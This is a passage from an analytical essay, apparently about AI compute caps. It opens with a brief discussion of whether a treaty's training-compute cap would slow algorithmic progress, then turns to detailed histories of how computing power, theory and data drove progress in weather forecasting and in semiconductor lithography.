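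The case against relying on a compute cap is that much algorithmic progress doesn't need large runs. About half of the innovations in Barnett's list would have been possible even under a cap at GPT-2's level of compute. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow experiments about 25,000 times larger than those in the original Transformer paper.

In the slowdown model, a cap on the size of single runs might not slow discovery at all, because a company could keep buying chips and running more experiments below the cap. Those experiments might become less informative as researchers exhaust the ideas that work at that size, but the model doesn't include this effect.

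Better data and distillation are a further problem for Forethought's argument, because both can improve models below the cap. If the treaty's inspectors allowed distillation from existing stronger models, a training run at the cap might match the equivalent of GPT-5's compute after about a year and a half, assuming Scher's best guess that efficiency improves 20-fold a year.

These objections make it risky to plan on the 13-month rate, even though the threefold rate probably overstates how much pure algorithmic progress would continue without larger runs. In the first section's example, five years at the threefold rate let eight chips match a run at the 10^25 threshold in eight months. At the 13-month rate, matching it in the same time would take about eighty chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

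## What made weather forecasts better?

The history of weather forecasting helps to show what computing power, theory and data can each do without the others. Forecasters have been short of computing power for a century, while AI developers have worked under legal limits on compute for only a few years. At various times, forecasters have also had more theory or data than they could use.

### How a computer forecasts the weather

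Numerical weather prediction uses physical equations for moving air, heat and gas pressure to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Instruments on land, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites measure the atmosphere. Forecasters then combine the measurements into an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid, a step known as data assimilation. From this estimate, a computer uses the equations to calculate the state of every point a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes that are too small for the grid.

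Data assimilation is necessary because instruments cover the globe unevenly and all of them make errors. Forecasters fill the gaps with their previous forecast, which already gives a fair idea of the weather now. Suppose that forecast gives 10°C at some point, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 13°C, with a typical error of 2. The best estimate is the x that minimises

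J(x) = (x − 10)²/1² + (x − 13)²/2²

which is 10.6°C. It is closer to the forecast because the forecast has the smaller error.

Real systems do this for millions of values at once. The method called 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational assimilation) finds the starting state from which the forecast model best reproduces all the measurements over several hours. In simplified form, it minimises

J(x) = (x − x_b)²/σ_b² + Σ (y_i − h_i(x))²/σ_i²

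where x_b is the previous forecast, y_i is a measurement, and the σs are typical errors. The term h_i(x) is what instrument i would have read if the atmosphere had started in state x. To calculate it, the computer has to run the forecast model forward to the moment of the measurement, and then do so again for each improved guess at x.

Assimilation takes a lot of computing. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran about 100 iterations for each 12-hour window. Bauer (2024), in *What if?*, estimates that assimilation takes about as much computing as the forecast that follows.

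A finer grid is more accurate but takes much more computation. Halving the distance between grid points gives four times as many columns of air. The computer also has to take time steps half as long, because the calculation can break down if air or waves cross too many grid cells in one step. A grid twice as fine therefore takes about 4 × 2 = 8 times as many operations. ECMWF now uses a 9-kilometre grid, and forecasters would like a 1-kilometre grid that can represent individual storms. By this rule, that would take 9³, or about 730, times as many operations. Bauer says only that it would take more than 100 times as much computation.

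### Theory without computers

Lewis Fry Richardson published a full method for calculating the weather in 1922. Charting Progress' *Getting the Conditions Right for Progress in Weather Forecasting* (2023) describes how he tested it by hand on the weather of 20 May 1910. He took about six weeks to draw up the forms and work out new values for two columns of air. He imagined a hall in which 64,000 people would do the arithmetic for the whole world.

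His forecast was also badly wrong, mainly because the winds and pressures in his starting data didn't quite fit together, and the equations turned the mismatch into huge false waves. Much later, the meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the forecast on a computer, corrected the technical faults, and got realistic results. Richardson therefore had workable equations and enough measurements for one region, but no good way to turn the measurements into a starting state. He needed both better starting data and a fast computer, because even a good forecast would have come weeks too late without the computer.

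Meteorologists largely ignored the method for decades. In 1950, Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first computer forecasts, made on ENIAC, an electronic computer built for the US Army. According to *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025), the team worked for 33 days and nights, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce. Much of that time went on handling punch cards, and the team thought better data input could halve the total.

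Even ENIAC couldn't handle Richardson's equations, so Charney's team used a much simpler model, called barotropic, in which air density depends only on pressure. Bauer and colleagues write that the full equations became practical only with the supercomputers of the 1970s. A simpler algorithm had therefore made up for some of the missing compute about twenty years earlier. However, its assumptions suited the weather of the eastern United States better than Britain's.

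### What happened in countries with fewer computers

Britain's Meteorological Office preferred a more realistic model that needed more computing, but it had no computer of its own. It borrowed time on other organizations' machines, including one built by a catering company. Yang finds little progress between 1956 and 1959, when the office bought a computer. American agencies had been issuing routine computer forecasts since 1955, and by 1960 these were starting to beat forecasts made by people.

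A lack of compute explains only part of the British delay. The office didn't begin routine forecasts until November 1965, six years after it got its first computer. It had just bought a faster one, but Yang gives much of the credit to a new director. He announced the launch a month after he started, while his staff were asking for another six to twelve months.

Japan had the opposite problem, a shortage of compute. Researchers in Tokyo published a series of papers on numerical forecasting from 1950, with little money and a slow computer made of electromechanical relays. The Japan Meteorological Agency bought an IBM 704 in 1959 and began routine forecasts the same year. The shortage had not stopped the research, but it had delayed the use of that research in forecasting.

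In 1948 the US State Department signalled that it would tightly restrict exports of computers, so a Swedish government board built its own, drawing heavily on von Neumann's design. The machine, BESK, was running by December 1953, and in September 1954 Sweden became the first country to make real-time numerical forecasts, during a military exercise. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had returned from the United States, brought in foreign colleagues and persuaded the air force to pay. Sweden got round the restriction with a published design and foreign expertise, much as Chinese AI developers, who face similar controls on chips, now benefit from American research.

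### Data that forecasters could not fully use

Forecasters had long known that they needed more observations. In the early twentieth century, the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes complained that daily forecasts used no measurements from the sea or the upper air. From about 1930, balloons carried instruments that sent readings back by radio. Satellites later covered the oceans too, which mattered most in the southern hemisphere, where there is little land and therefore few weather stations or balloons.

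A satellite measures radiation from a deep layer of the atmosphere at whatever moment it passes over, rather than the air temperature at a grid point. With 4D-Var, forecasters can use these readings directly, because h_i(x) can include a calculation of the radiation the satellite would have measured. ECMWF adopted 4D-Var in 1997, after more than ten years of development, and other major centres followed between 2000 and 2009.

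Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere. Bauer and colleagues show that the two converged after 1999, and they attribute this to a new way of using satellite data. Both hemispheres share the same forecast model and computers, so more computing power alone would not obviously have helped the south more than the north. But forecasters needed large computers to run 4D-Var, the new method for using the data, every day. New satellite instruments were also coming into use, so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

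More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Each forecast uses only about 5 to 10 per cent of the available satellite data, and Bauer and colleagues say this portion contains most of the information that matters. In 2015 forecasters were still short of certain measurements, especially of high-level winds in the tropics.

### How much better have forecasts become?

A common measure of skill is how well a forecast predicts departures from the usual pressure pattern about 5 kilometres up. By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade. Bauer and colleagues found that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980, which is also a gain of about one day per decade.

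Over the same decades, computing power for forecasting grew about tenfold every five years, so each extra day of skill came with a hundredfold increase in operations. Chaos helps explain why such large increases bring such modest gains. Small errors in the starting state grow as the forecast runs. If they grow by a similar factor each day, forecasters have to shrink the initial error by that factor to gain one more day.

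Forecasts have continued to improve. ECMWF upgraded its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that this improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent. The ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the outcome is, had its largest gain in upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The upgrade cut the number of large errors in temperature and wind near the ground by about 10 per cent, but improved rainfall forecasts by only 0.5 to 1 per cent.

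### Can the inputs be separated?

Bauer and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly divide the credit between models, assimilation and observations, because the contributions are "interdependent". A more accurate model makes it easier to spot errors in the observations and use more of them, which in turn gives the model a better starting point. But researchers have found several ways to hold one input fixed while others change.

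In a reanalysis, a centre assimilates decades of old observations with a single, fixed system. ECMWF's best-known reanalysis, ERA5, uses the 2016 version of the IFS. If forecasts from a fixed system improve over the decades, the reason must be better observations or more predictable weather, because the model and the method haven't changed.

ECMWF also uses ERA5 as a baseline for its current forecasts. Both use broadly the same observations and predict the same weather, so the difference in accuracy between them mainly reflects better models, assimilation methods and computers. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* shows this difference growing from 2009 to 2025, so better observations can't be the only cause of recent progress. The comparison is imperfect because ERA5's system dates from 2016 and may not be able to make full use of data from newer instruments.

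It also can't separate methods from computing power. The 2024 upgrade, for example, added temperature readings from two metres above the ground to 4D-Var. Weather stations had collected such readings for generations, so only the way of using them was new. But the upgrade also ran part of the assimilation on a finer grid, which takes more compute.

Forecasters can also withhold one type of observation, rerun the forecasts, and measure how much worse they get. Forecasters use these experiments to decide what to buy, since a new satellite system can cost billions of pounds. ECMWF's *OSEs with IFS and AIFS* compares how a physical model and a machine-learned model perform without each of four kinds of data: conventional measurements, microwave readings, infrared readings, and satellite navigation signals that bend as they pass through the atmosphere. The result depends on which other observations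 remain. Two instruments that measure nearly the same thing will each look dispensable, although losing both could seriously harm the forecasts.

A third way to improve forecasts is to supply missing information. A six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 was badly wrong. Bauer and colleagues traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When researchers reran the forecast but kept that region close to its later, corrected state, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. They did not need to change the rest of the model or the computer. The figure probably overstates the benefit of better observations alone, because the correction continued during the forecast and so also removed the model's own errors in that region. This is also a single case, chosen because the forecast failed.

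### Forecasts without the equations

Machine-learned models seem to contradict this history, because they produce better forecasts than the physical models with far less computing. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) are neural networks that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They train on pairs of atmospheric states six hours apart, learning to predict the later state from the earlier one. To forecast ten days, they apply this step 40 times, whereas ECMWF's physical model in 2015 needed 1,440 steps of ten minutes each.

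ECMWF put the AIFS into regular service in February 2025, and an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report that its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the IFS. For rainfall, it gives half a day to a day of extra warning. At the long-run rate of a day per decade, that would be five to ten years of progress, although that rate is for forecasts of pressure patterns rather than rain.

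The comparison slightly overstates the learned model's efficiency, because the AIFS uses a 31-kilometre grid and so has about one-twelfth as many columns as the 9-kilometre IFS. But the coarser grid explains only a small part of the difference in compute. Bauer gives rough figures for how many nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) each job takes.

| Job | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|
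| Physical analyses and forecasts, each cycle | 1,000 to 5,000, with ordinary processors | hours |
| Machine-learned forecast | 1, with graphics processors | minutes |
| Reanalysis | 500, with ordinary processors | years |

The last row matters because learned models train on reanalysis, usually about 40 years of ERA5. Five hundred nodes running for just one year is 4.4 million node-hours. The compute used to produce the reanalysis is left out of the figure for each forecast, just as the usual count for a distilled AI model leaves out the larger model it was distilled from.

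Reanalysis also contains a good deal of physics. Where observations are sparse, the physical model fills the gaps in a way that keeps wind, pressure and temperature consistent. *Learning from nature* (2025) points out that machine-learned models pick up these relationships from the data. They can still outperform the physical model because observations correct its output in ERA5 every few hours, so they learn from something close to the actual weather.

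Most learned models also need a physical model every day. Dance (2025) notes that the AIFS and the IFS both start from an analysis made by data assimilation. The AIFS therefore replaces the last step of the forecast, but not the observations or the estimate of the present state.

### What happens when the starting data improve?

ECMWF upgraded the IFS again in 2026, which allowed an unusually direct test of how learned models depend on their data. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) ran several models for two months from both the old and the new analysis. They compared upper-air forecasts with the corresponding analysis and surface forecasts with weather station observations.

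The upgrade improved the physical model's forecasts but not those of any learned model. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the AIFS got worse. Those three had all received extra training on recent ECMWF analyses, which normally improves forecasts but also makes a model more dependent on the quirks of those analyses. ECMWF had to include data from the new system when it trained the next version of the AIFS.

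Better starting data therefore did not immediately help models trained on older data. This is similar to what happened with satellites before 4D-Var, but the remedy, retraining, takes far less time than the ten years forecasters spent developing 4D-Var.

Learned models also have weaknesses that average scores can hide. The AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the IFS but tends to underestimate the storms' strength. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* describes a study in which physical models did better than learned ones on heat, cold and wind events in 2018 and 2020 that broke records set between 1979 and 2017. A likely reason, given by Govett, Bah and colleagues (2024) in *Exascale Computing and Data Handling*, is that the past data used to train learned models contain few or no such events.

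Many learned models also blur their forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, a model that minimises its average squared error will predict half a storm in each. *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution* (Penny, 2026) cites a finding that early learned models couldn't resolve features smaller than about 500 to 700 kilometres across, despite a nominal grid spacing of a quarter of a degree. Blurring may explain some of the learned models' advantage in average error. It can't explain all of it, because ECMWF's learned ensemble also beats the physical one on scores that blurring improves much less.

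The two kinds of model work well together. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) ran the physical IFS on a 9-kilometre grid but continually pulled its large-scale patterns towards the AIFS forecast, which is better at that scale. The physics still determined the fine detail. Compared with the ordinary IFS, the hybrid gained up to 12 to 18 hours of skill outside the tropics and about a day and a half within them. It saves no compute, since both models have to run.

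### Forecasting directly from observations

Forecasters would need neither reanalysis nor data assimilation if a network could learn from raw observations and start its forecasts from them. ECMWF researchers tested this idea with *GraphDOP* (2024), a network that trains on past measurements and predicts future ones without a physical model. They report skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. They also found its forecasts of a sudden Arctic freeze and Hurricane Ian good enough to suggest that it had learned how different parts of the Earth system interact.

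That is a remarkable result for a system taught no physics, but the older approach is still needed. Penny judges that learned models show weaknesses when they handle the whole process from observations to forecast, and that starting from a conventional analysis hides those weaknesses. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphDOP as one of two parallel streams at ECMWF. The other still uses 4D-Var and supplies both the IFS and the AIFS.

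Two newer systems remove different parts of the usual process. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) presents a system that starts its forecasts from measurements by weather stations, ships and balloons, but still relies on ERA5. The paper compares the system with GraphDOP and the IFS up to ten days ahead. It describes the comparison with GraphDOP as uneven, because GraphDOP also uses satellite data and the new system can't. The new system accepts only measurements of quantities that ERA5 contains, such as temperature, which excludes satellites' radiation readings.

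*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) goes further but covers only the mainland United States. Its system, ObsCast, first learns to produce an analysis from observations, and then learns to forecast that analysis. The researchers compared it with the American government's 3-kilometre regional model and with global models. They also checked it at weather stations left out of training, which is a good safeguard against a model that merely memorises local conditions. But a region with dense observations is the easiest place to forecast without a physical model, so success there is little evidence that the approach would work over the open ocean.

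Replacing only the assimilation step has also proved difficult. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Transforming NOAA Data Assimilation with Machine Learning* (2026), a report for the American weather and ocean agency, finds that progress in using machine learning to bring observations into forecasts is still limited. Penny describes an experiment that repeatedly updated several models with surface pressure measurements. All the learned models did worse than a coarse physical model, and only one of them, which combined physics with machine learning, ran for more than 30 days. One problem is that 4D-Var requires calculating how a small change in the starting state would alter the forecast, and learned models often give noisy or unphysical results.

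The NOAA board wants longer archives of observations, finer reanalyses and more graphics processors. It says limited access to these processors is already holding back research on learned assimilation, especially at universities. Learned models have cut the compute needed for a daily forecast, but research still needs it. The same distinction between running a model and improving it matters for AI.

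### Has progress levelled off?

Penny argues that learned weather models advanced rapidly over the last five years but have "plateaued" in the last two or three. His evidence is a chart by Rasp, in *Progress of AI-weather models over time*, which compares errors in three-day forecasts of upper-air pressure patterns. The chart ends in November 2024, so it doesn't cover 2025 or 2026. Researchers also tested the models on different years and in different ways, so Rasp advises readers to allow for an error of about 10 per cent either way, which could easily hide small improvements.

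A small amount of newer evidence supports Penny's view. ECMWF's technical advisers noted in October 2025 that the AIFS and several other learned models had become slightly less skilful over the previous 12 months. This could be chance, since the weather is harder to predict in some years, or the models' training data could be going out of date.

The claim doesn't hold for physical models. Rasp wrote that ECMWF's upper-air skill had been roughly constant for about four years, but the November 2024 upgrade brought the largest improvement in over a decade. The threat to these models is cost. Bauer expects that if forecasting centres keep refining their models at the old pace, each will soon need a computer costing €150 million to €250 million, which public budgets may not cover.

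If learned models have stalled, their shared training data are a plausible cause. Networks with very different designs reach similar scores, and nearly all of them were trained on ERA5, whose physics dates from 2016. More data of the same kind might not help much. The NOAA board cites a model that used only seven variables on a coarse grid but came close to the leading learned models in forecasts about a week ahead. The board adds that extreme weather and fine detail may need larger datasets.

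Better data might help more, and Penny suggests that the next big improvement may have to wait for ERA6, the planned successor to ERA5. Judging by Bauer's figures, a centre has to run a physical model on hundreds of nodes for years to produce such a dataset.

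## What made computer chips better?

Weather forecasters could count on ten times more computing power every five years partly because chips kept getting better. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny electrical switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. A modern chip contains tens of billions of them. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* traces the trend back half a century. No physical principle guarantees it. Chipmakers kept it going with better light sources, lenses, materials, measurements and software. Some of these inputs stalled while others improved, which gives some idea of how far one can replace another.

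### How chipmakers print a chip

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Hacker's *How ASML took over the world* explains how they make a layer. They coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that softens in light, and shine light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. They wash away the softened parts and use charged gas to cut the pattern into the silicon underneath, leaving grooves. Later they fill grooves like these with metal to connect the transistors.

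In lithography, the process used to print chips, lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern on its way from the mask to the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, according to ASML's *Lithography principles*. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

Finer printing lets manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip. If every feature becomes 30 per cent smaller in both directions, each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit in the same space.

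### The resolution formula

A simple formula gives the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else chipmakers can do to sharpen the print, as ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains. For a single exposure, ASML puts the physical limit of k₁ at 0.25.

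Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the lens reach an aperture of 1.35, whereas no lens working in air can exceed 1. With a k₁ of 0.28, the smallest feature is

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. Most have an aperture of 0.33, so with a k₁ of 0.3 the smallest feature is

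0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in immersion lithography, but the features it prints are only about 3.3 times smaller. Glass absorbs EUV light, so EUV machines have to use mirrors, and the aperture of these mirrors is only a quarter as large as that of an immersion lens.

The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, raise the aperture to 0.55, which by the same calculation gives about 7 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* gives 13 nanometres for ordinary EUV machines and 8 for High-NA, figures that correspond to a k₁ slightly above 0.3.

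Because the three factors multiply, a 10 per cent reduction in k₁ helps as much as a 10 per cent reduction in wavelength. But one factor can substitute for another only up to a point, because each has a limit. To print 12-nanometre features in one exposure, an immersion machine would need a k₁ of 0.086, about a third of the physical minimum, so better software could not have made up for its longer wavelength.

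### Which factor improved when?

For many generations of chips, the main improvement was the shorter wavelength of the light used to print them. Chipmakers moved from mercury lamps to lasers with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, and then to 193 nanometres. They stayed at 193 for years because extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) took much longer to develop than they had hoped.

When IBM could no longer rely on shorter wavelengths, it shrank chip features first by raising the numerical aperture and then mainly through computation, according to *Review of computational lithography modeling* (Lai, 2012). IBM raised the aperture by 12 per cent for its 2005 generation of chips and by 29 per cent for the 2007 generation, when it introduced immersion. The increase fell to 8 per cent for the 2009 generation and to zero for the 2011 generation. Lai credits computation, which lowered k₁, as the main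 source of shrinking in those last two generations. Computation was not enough for the 2013 generation, so IBM planned to print the finest layers in more than one exposure.

Chipmakers also lowered k₁ by shining light on the mask at an angle, improving the photoresist, and controlling focus and brightness more tightly. SemiWiki calculates that an immersion machine can tell apart two points of light 87 nanometres from each other, using the classic test, in which the constant is 0.61. With these combined improvements, chipmakers now print lines less than half that wide using the same wavelength and lens, although lines and points are not strictly comparable.

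A better component often forces chipmakers to change several others. High-NA optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of the usual fourfold, so a standard mask covers only half the normal area. To make a large chip, the machine has to print two halves and join them precisely, which lowers its output from as many as 175 wafers an hour to about 125. ASML, Intel, Samsung and TSMC therefore want masks twice as long. Their suppliers would have to replace equipment built around a mask size that has been standard since the 1990s.

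### Calculating the shape of the mask

Light spreads as it passes through the tiny openings in a mask, which distorts the print. *EAAUnet-ILT* describes how lines come out too short and sharp corners become round. In optical proximity correction, engineers change the mask to cancel out these distortions. For example, they may lengthen a line that would otherwise print too short, or add a small square at a corner.

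Lai dates simple corrections of this kind to the 1980s. Engineers later wrote general rules for them, but as features shrank, the effect of each shape began to depend on everything around it. Engineers then switched to simulation software, which divides the edges of every shape into short segments, calculates what the mask would print, and compares the result with the design. It moves each segment to reduce the error, checks that a mask maker could still produce the new shape, and starts again.

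According to Lai, IBM was correcting about 150 billion segments per chip in 2012, using clusters of hundreds of processors. An older trade article, Semiconductor Digest's *Future challenges in computational lithography*, estimates that correcting one advanced microprocessor took a single processor about ten years, or a thousand processors four days. That estimate assumed perfect focus and brightness, and allowing for the small variations in a real factory would have taken about a century of processor time, or more than five weeks on the same thousand processors. Engineers knew how to make better masks but lacked the computing power to calculate them.

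Inverse lithography is more ambitious. The software is free to choose almost any mask shape, and in simplified form it looks for the mask M that minimises

Σ (Z(M) − T)²

where T is the pattern the designer wants and Z(M) is the pattern that M would print. *Adaptive reinforcement learning for lithography optimization* gives the full version, which also penalises masks that are hard to make or sensitive to small errors. Like 4D-Var in weather forecasting, the method works backwards from the result to the input.

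*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that inverse lithography usually takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary correction. Graphics processors have cut the time from weeks to days for deep ultraviolet masks, but inverse lithography is still too slow for most mass production with EUV. Shorter wavelengths have not reduced the need for computation, because EUV light casts shadows on the mask and arrives in so few photons that chance affects the print, and both effects make the simulation harder.

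Most recent figures for these workloads come from companies that sell computing hardware or services. AWS claims that correcting one chip often takes thousands of processor cores several hours. Mukhopadhyay and many of the coauthors work for Nvidia, and the others work for the Belgian research centre imec. They report that Nvidia's software, running on its own graphics processors, made corrections 34 times faster on average than a conventional system. They then used some of the time saved to correct for small errors in focus, which left the software 14 times faster. When imec printed the patterns, edges were 19 per cent closer to their intended positions than with conventional masks, and the range of focus and brightness that gave a good print was 35 per cent wider. The conventional masks had no focus correction because it would have taken too long, so this is fairly direct evidence that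 more compute improves the print.

Faster chips were not enough to produce that speed-up. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

a rule known as Amdahl's law. Simulating the light often takes about half of the correction time, so even an infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed. The rest is mostly geometry, such as finding where shapes overlap, which suits graphics processors badly. Nvidia had to write new algorithms for almost every step before its hardware could help much.

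### Software that lays out the chip

Nobody could place and connect billions of transistors by hand, so engineers describe what a chip should do, and design software turns the description into small standard circuits, arranges them, connects them and checks the result. One check confirms that the layout follows the factory's rules, such as how close two wires may be. DeepChip's *Calibre scales 2,048 CPUs 16nm 700mm2 full chip DRC in 3.5 hours* (2017) reports a vendor's test in which 2,048 processors checked one large chip in 3.5 hours. The same work would have taken a single processor about ten months.

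Existing chips therefore supply the compute needed to design the next ones and to calculate their masks. But better chips only partly drive further improvement, because they don't by themselves produce shorter wavelengths, purer materials or better mirrors. Chipmakers also need more computation for each new generation, so some of the gain from faster chips goes into making the next ones.

### Learning from wafers

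Chipmakers also need data, because simulations leave out much of what happens in a factory. A speck of dust, an uneven film or a slight misalignment can ruin a chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If faults occur at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the yield of a chip with area A is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

At 0.5 faults per square centimetre, about 61 per cent of 1-square-centimetre chips work, but only 2 per cent of 8-square-centimetre chips do. Cutting the fault rate to 0.1 raises those shares to 90 and 45 per cent. The largest chips a standard machine can print in one exposure are slightly bigger than 8 square centimetres, so big AI processors depend heavily on low fault rates.

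Engineers find the causes of faults by measuring wafers throughout production. ASML's machines take these measurements with sensors, electron beams and light scattered off the printed patterns, according to the company's *Lenses and mirrors*. Engineers match the measurements to the chips that later fail and look for what the failures have in common. If failures cluster near the edge of the wafer, for example, engineers may suspect the machine that spreads the photoresist. They change one setting, run more wafers and measure again.

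Mask calculations also depend on measurements. Chipmakers can't simulate every chemical reaction in the photoresist across a whole chip, so they use faster formulas fitted to test wafers. Lai points out that formulas with less physics generally need more data. In the imec experiment, researchers took 7,350 electron-microscope images to check the printed patterns. The next generation of chips has new shapes and materials, so engineers have to collect much of this data again.

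Factories generate these data as they produce chips, and competitors can't easily copy them. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* reports that ASML took nearly two decades after its EUV prototype to solve the technology's yield problems. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) reports that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, attributes part of its recent fall in costs to better yields and a more mature process. Global Times is a Chinese state-owned newspaper, and CXMT published no yield figure there, but a factory that produces more wafers should also learn faster.

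### More researchers for each doubling

Chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep doubling the density of chips every two years, the pace known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of density divided by the effective number of researchers, so an 18-fold rise in researchers at a steady growth rate cuts productivity to an eighteenth. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that an earlier draft put the decline at 6.8 per cent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

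Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors per chip than the first did. On this view, it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more researchers, and there is no reason to treat exponential growth as normal. This is a fair criticism of the interpretation, but chipmakers still could not have kept density doubling on schedule with the research staff of the 1970s.

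Density still grew much faster than research effort, at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year compared with about 7 per cent, so each percentage point of growth in effort went with about five points of growth in density. The corresponding figure cited earlier for OpenAI was about one, but that was for experiment compute rather than researchers. These figures can't show how much of the growth in density came from research and how much from larger factories and greater demand.

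### When smaller transistors stopped saving power

Until about 2005, shrinking transistors also made them faster and reduced the power each one used, so a chip could have twice as many without using more electricity. This trend is called Dennard scaling.

A chip's power use is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × switching speed

where capacitance is how much charge a transistor stores for each volt. Suppose every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its old size. Twice as many transistors fit, each has 0.7 times the capacitance and can switch 1.4 times as fast, and the voltage can also fall to 0.7. Power use becomes 2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, which is about 1, so it hardly changes. If the voltage stays the same, power use roughly doubles.

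Voltage stopped falling as it should because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but could not keep making them all run faster without overheating it. This slowed gains in the speed of programs that carry out one instruction after another. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite figures showing that processors got more than 50 per cent faster at such programs each year from about 1986 to 2003, which compounds to roughly a thousandfold. From 2015 to 2017, they got less than 4 per cent faster each year. At 4 per cent a year, doubling the speed takes about 18 years.

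Designers instead used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, and to build specialised chips such as graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. This worked very well for neural networks, because training them consists mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel. It helped much less with programs that can't be split up. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, unlimited cores can make it at most ten times faster.

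Progress therefore continued after one of its main trends had ended, but programmers had to do more of the work. Before 2005, an old program ran faster on a new chip with no changes, but afterwards programmers often had to rewrite it to get much benefit, as Nvidia did for mask correction. Parallel chips could substitute for faster transistors only where somebody could find a suitable algorithm.

### China's advanced chips without EUV

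Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying EUV machines, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has had to make advanced chips with immersion machines. This is an unusually clear test of whether other inputs can replace a missing one. Other chipmakers also had to work without EUV machines while the technology was delayed. By 2010, they could make 22-nanometre features by exposing a wafer several times with 193-nanometre light.

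Chipmakers can use repeated patterning to place lines closer together than the resolution formula allows in a single exposure. An immersion machine can print lines 40 nanometres wide with 40-nanometre gaps between them, so the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is 80 nanometres. The chipmaker then coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line, which leaves two thin walls. These walls have a pitch of 40 nanometres. Repeating the process on the walls can in principle reduce the pitch to 20 nanometres.

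Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe what their team found when it took apart a Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei using its N+3 process. The team compared the processor with a chip that TSMC made on N6, an older process that does use EUV.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
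| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm, from quadruple patterning | about 40 nm, from double patterning |
| Pitch of the next layer | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard circuit designs | one set found | two sets, for density and for speed |

SMIC matched the density of N6 without EUV. Its finest wires are closer together than those in the chips Intel now sells on its newest process, 18A, where the pitch is 36 nanometres. But Ahmad and Wagner caution that this is one favourable measurement. Intel delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for wiring on the front, so it doesn't need such fine wires. Overall, SMIC's N+3 process has 38 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than Intel's densest version of 18A. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same chip, also found N+3 well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

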